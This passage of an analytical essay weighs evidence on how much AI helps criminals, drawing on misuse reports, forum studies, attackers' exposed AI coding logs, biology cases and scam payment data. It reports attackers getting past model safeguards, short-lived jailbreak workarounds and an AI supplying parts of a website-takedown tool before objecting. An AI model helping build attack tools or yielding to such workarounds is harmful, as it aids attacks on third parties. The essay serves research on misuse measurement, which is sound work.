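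The report defines uplift as how much more harm someone causes with AI than without it, and considers the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The investigators estimated the harm without AI, and nobody observed similar attackers working without AI.

Part of the disagreement is about what "lowering the barrier" means. If AI lets one skilled person do the work of ten, a large attack needs fewer people. That could be dangerous, but it doesn't show that an unskilled person could do the same work. Hughes and colleagues write mainly about skill, while many of Anthropic's examples are about labour.

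The samples also differ. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it found and are not typical of misuse. The forum researchers wanted to know what ordinary participants do. Both accounts could accurately describe the same population, as in this invented example.

| Invented figures | People who try AI | People whom AI enables to succeed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
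| Skilled people | 500 | 200 | 40% |

Someone reading a forum would see that 99% of beginners fail and that most of the useful adoption is among skilled people. An investigator who looks only at successful operations would find that beginners ran a third of them, and might conclude that skill is no longer necessary. The uplift is 1 percentage point for beginners and 40 for skilled people, but the beginners still add 100 successes. Neither sample is enough to fill in the table, because forum posts don't reliably record successes and the company's cases don't include failures.

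The sources of the two accounts also have different interests. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. An AI company may also benefit from making its models look powerful, but it has reasons to play down the harm they do. On the forums, experienced members often mock beginners who post what they made with AI, which could discourage others from reporting success.

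### Files that attackers left behind

In 2026, Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, published an analysis of files that attackers had left exposed. AI coding tools often save a log of the user's requests on the machine where they run, and some attackers failed to protect these logs. The logs can show what a person asked for, what the AI produced and what went wrong, in far more detail than a forum post.

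Talos concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI can do for them. Novices produced working malicious tools, but these had few functions and little prospect of improvement. Advanced users built much more capable systems. Talos agrees with the forum study about who gains most, but gives more weight to novices now being able to make something at all.

One of the novices, who seemed to understand little about programming, had AI build a tool for knocking websites offline. The AI began to object only after it had supplied the basic functions. The person already seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked devices. Ready-made tools of this kind existed long before chatbots, so we can't tell from the log whether the person would otherwise have found or bought one, or given up.

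Another case involved someone who knew the bulk email business well but was much weaker at programming. AI did most of the engineering on a system designed to handle tens of millions of addresses, and Talos judged that AI had significantly expanded what this person could do. But the system failed repeatedly, and much of the AI's work went to fixing problems that its earlier changes had caused. The logs contain drafts for a later email campaign but don't show whether anyone sent them. Counting finished drafts as successes would overstate what the person achieved.

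In a case involving stolen login credentials, Talos recovered the operator's instructions to the AI, the resulting tools and their output, but no conversation. The operator had started from attack code that was already public, so a fair baseline would be the same person with that code and no AI.

The sample includes only AI users who carelessly left their files exposed, so it probably misses the most careful attackers. Talos does not say how many people the sample covers. It includes no non-users, and the published cases are illustrations, so we can't use them to calculate a success rate.

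Talos and the forum researchers also reached different conclusions about safeguards. Talos says they gave little protection, because most of the attackers got the models to comply. Hughes and colleagues found that safeguards were causing real difficulties, and forum members complained that workarounds rarely lasted more than a week. Selection could explain much of this difference, because people who get past the safeguards leave long logs, while those who give up after a few refusals leave hardly any files to find but may well complain on a forum.

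### Scientists doing risky biology

Anthropic's September report also covers biology. The CNN story *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. The scientists had bypassed regional access controls and tried to hide the purpose of their work. In one 30-day period, Anthropic identified about 35 concerning research efforts.

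Anthropic could not tell whether any of the scientists meant harm. Volz explains in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (The New York Times) that the same research can lead to vaccines or to more dangerous pathogens. We can't infer from the count of 35 efforts how many had a harmful purpose. If one in ten did, there would be three or four such cases a month, but at one in a thousand there would probably be none.

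The people in the five cases were working scientists, so their baseline is high. They already had training, and probably colleagues, journals and a laboratory. AI may have saved them a lot of time without enabling anything they could not have done without it. It may also have helped them work outside their expertise, where the uplift could be much larger. To distinguish these possibilities, investigators would need to know what each scientist had done before and how similar scientists were doing without Claude.

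Success is also hard to define here. In one case McPhillips describes, a user asked for help with a grant application for risky virus research. AI might improve the application, or even get it funded, without changing whether the experiments work. In the Change.org study, AI made petitions better written without making them more successful.

Anthropic banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. That may have been a sensible precaution even though nobody had shown any uplift. The cases show that capable people sought Claude's help with dangerous research, and a developer can reasonably act on that before it knows how much Claude helped them.

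### Scam operations that paid AI vendors

Cryptocurrency payments provide the nearest thing to a comparison of criminals who use AI with criminals who don't. Chainalysis, a company that traces such payments, can see how much money a scam collects and whether it has paid a known AI vendor. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, presented to a US Senate committee in January 2026, reports the results. The vendors were Chinese, many of them on the messaging service Telegram, and offered face-swapping software, deepfakes and language models.

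| | Scams with a visible payment to an AI vendor | Other scams | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Burns Koven takes these figures as signs that AI helps scammers manage more victims at once and makes larger scams more persuasive. The figures fit the first idea better. Daily revenue and the number of transfers are both about nine times higher, so the typical payment seems to be about the same size in both groups. This check is rough because it compares a median with an average.

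The testimony does not describe any matching, and large operations are probably more likely to buy AI because they have more money, more staff and better connections to the criminal suppliers who sell it. Differences in size alone could explain the whole gap in average revenue. Suppose that large operations collect $5 million each and small ones $400,000, and that AI does not change either figure. If 61% of the AI buyers are large, compared with 7% of the others, the averages are about $3.2 million and $720,000, almost exactly the figures in the table.

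The E-value for a ratio of 4.5 is about 8.5. A hidden trait could explain the entire ratio if it were 8.5 times as common among AI buyers and made average revenue 8.5 times as high. A trait that strong would be implausible in many medical studies, but not for scams, which range from one person with a fake profile to compounds that hold large numbers of trafficked workers.

Burns Koven's other comparisons support this suspicion. Scams that bought phishing kits, packages for making fake websites, were 688 times as effective in dollar terms as regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. These ratios more likely arise because buying almost any professional service marks an operation as large and organised. If they all measured causal effects, a phishing kit would multiply revenue by about 150 times as much as AI does.

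Chainalysis could also be more likely to detect AI use in large operations than in small ones. Chainalysis classes a scam as linked to AI if it can see a payment to an AI vendor. An operation with thousands of known transactions has more chances to reveal such a payment than one with ten, even if both use AI equally.

A scam that collapses in its first week may never buy AI, while a successful one may buy it with money it has already made. A comparison of total revenue includes money made before the first purchase, even though the AI can't have helped produce it.

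One error lowers the ratio instead of raising it. Burns Koven notes that many scammers buy AI through ordinary payment channels, which leave no trace in the cryptocurrency records, so some of the apparent non-users are users. If 10% of the comparison group were hidden users who earned $3.2 million on average, the true non-users would average about $443,000, and the ratio would be 7.2 instead of 4.5. That larger ratio would still include any difference in size between users and non-users, so it would not be a better estimate of the effect of AI.

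The outcome measure is better than in most records of misuse, because Chainalysis can calculate revenue the same way for both groups. But a scam that never receives a payment leaves nothing to trace, so the comparison covers only operations that had at least some success and can't show whether AI helps more people get started.

Chainalysis could do a much stronger analysis with the same data, because each payment has a date. It could match each operation that buys AI with others of the same type and age that had similar revenue over the previous months but had not yet bought AI. It would then compare how the two groups' revenue changed after the purchase. If the buyers were growing faster than their matches before the purchase, the matching would have failed.

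Another option is to compare scam operations that bought AI with ones that bought a different service from the same marketplaces. Both groups would have the money and connections to shop there, which removes part of the difference between professionals and amateurs. Neither design could separate the effect of AI from the effect of hiring if an operation bought AI in the same week that it hired 50 people. The estimate would also be of AI's effect on an organisation's revenue rather than on one person's chance of success.

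### The comparison that is still missing

No published study appears to have matched AI users with similar non-users on a hazardous task and measured who succeeded. Hughes and colleagues' review of earlier research on AI and cybercrime supports this. They describe most of that research as speculative and found only three studies with data from criminal forums, one of which relied mainly on interviews with law enforcement. Other researchers surveyed the public, collected cases from the press or tested models in a laboratory, and Luu and Samuel counted reports without identifying AI users.

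| Evidence | Includes non-users? | Measures success? | Adjusts for earlier differences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guru and colleagues, banned accounts | No | No | No |
| Hughes and colleagues, criminal forums | Not as a defined group | Only by what people say | No |
| Talos, attackers' files | No | In some cases | No |
| Anthropic, September cases | No | In some cases | No |
| Burns Koven, scam payments | Yes, mixed with hidden users | Yes, as revenue | None described |
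| NeuroGrid hacking contest | Yes | Yes | No |

The NeuroGrid contest has the best structure of these, although it was legal and harmless. Matching its teams on their scores from earlier contests, before they used AI, would produce the kind of study that is missing, though for a proxy task.

No single organisation holds all the records needed to study real misuse. KEYT quotes Anthropic as arguing that AI providers can see real-world use that even governments can't. This is true of their own users, but providers can't see what non-users do or what happens after a chat ends. Police and security firms see more of the outcomes, but often don't know whether the attacker used AI.

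Some evidence may be unpublished, since the commercial and security concerns that keep some uplift trials private would apply even more strongly to a study of real offenders. The lack of a published estimate is therefore not a sign that uplift is small. The records published so far would look much the same whether the users behind a developer's hundreds of banned accounts had depended on its model or nearly all would have managed without it.
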